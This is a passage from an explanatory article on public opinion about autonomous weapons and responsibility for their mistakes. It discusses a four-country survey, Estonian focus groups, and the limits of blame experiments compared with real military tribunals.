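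| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 | 3.89 |

The last use had the least support in all nine countries, and support fell most sharply where a machine used lethal force without a human. But only the British average was below 4, the true midpoint of the scale (the paper gives it as 3.5). The item described a defence system, and an attack system would probably have had less support. Between about a quarter and a third of respondents in these four countries did not rate this use.

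Respondents' answers also depended on how the question described the machine. In the same four countries, they agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control (averages were between 6.12 and 6.17 out of 7). Yet many of the same people were fairly neutral about a system that destroys enemy units by itself. Perhaps they did not think of enemy units as people, or they made an exception for defence.

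Jungherr and colleagues found that overall support for the six uses was most strongly associated with how beneficial people thought AI was in general. Each additional point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy barely predicted overall support, though it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous weapon. These correlations come from a single survey and cannot establish causation. Respondents were also not asked who should answer for a mistake, so we don't know whether they disliked the autonomous weapon because nobody would be to blame.

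*Military AI and autonomous weapon systems*, Pekarev's (2024) dissertation on research in Estonia, draws on six focus groups with 53 members of the public, four in Estonian and two in Russian, and on separate in-depth interviews with military experts. One of his questions was who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Such conversations let people name someone no questionnaire lists, or answer that nobody would be responsible, and explain why. But focus groups with 53 people cannot show how common an opinion is in Estonia, let alone elsewhere.

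The focus groups met online in spring 2021. Moderators showed them a video in which a remote operator activated an armed ground vehicle, which then attacked an armoured vehicle by itself. Seeing a human start the attack may have made it easier for participants to think of someone to blame. The research team collected its data for a European project on unmanned ground vehicles, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made drones widely familiar. Pekarev fears a legal vacuum in which "war crimes happen without actual war criminals".

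### From a questionnaire to a tribunal

None of this research shows how a military court would treat a real General Smith. Participants in Kneer and Christen's experiment knew from the story what had happened. A court would first have to establish whether the aircraft recognised the surrender, which the general's lawyers would probably dispute. The court would then have to apply the law to what he knew and could have prevented, and it could not try EMEX2.

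The participants also answered alone and within minutes, and their answers had no consequences for anyone. Judges hear both sides, discuss the case and usually have to give reasons, which might make them less willing to blame a machine. Army investigators may be more willing to, because they may know the general personally or depend on him for a promotion, and blaming a faulty aircraft would be convenient for everyone except the manufacturer. People who take paid surveys online have no such motives, and they haven't lost a relative in the bombing.

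Researchers could get closer to a real investigation by giving serving officers a file with incomplete logs and witnesses who contradict each other. Half would read that a human pilot dropped the bomb, and the other half that software did. The officers would recommend what should happen to the general, whose orders and warnings would be the same in both versions.
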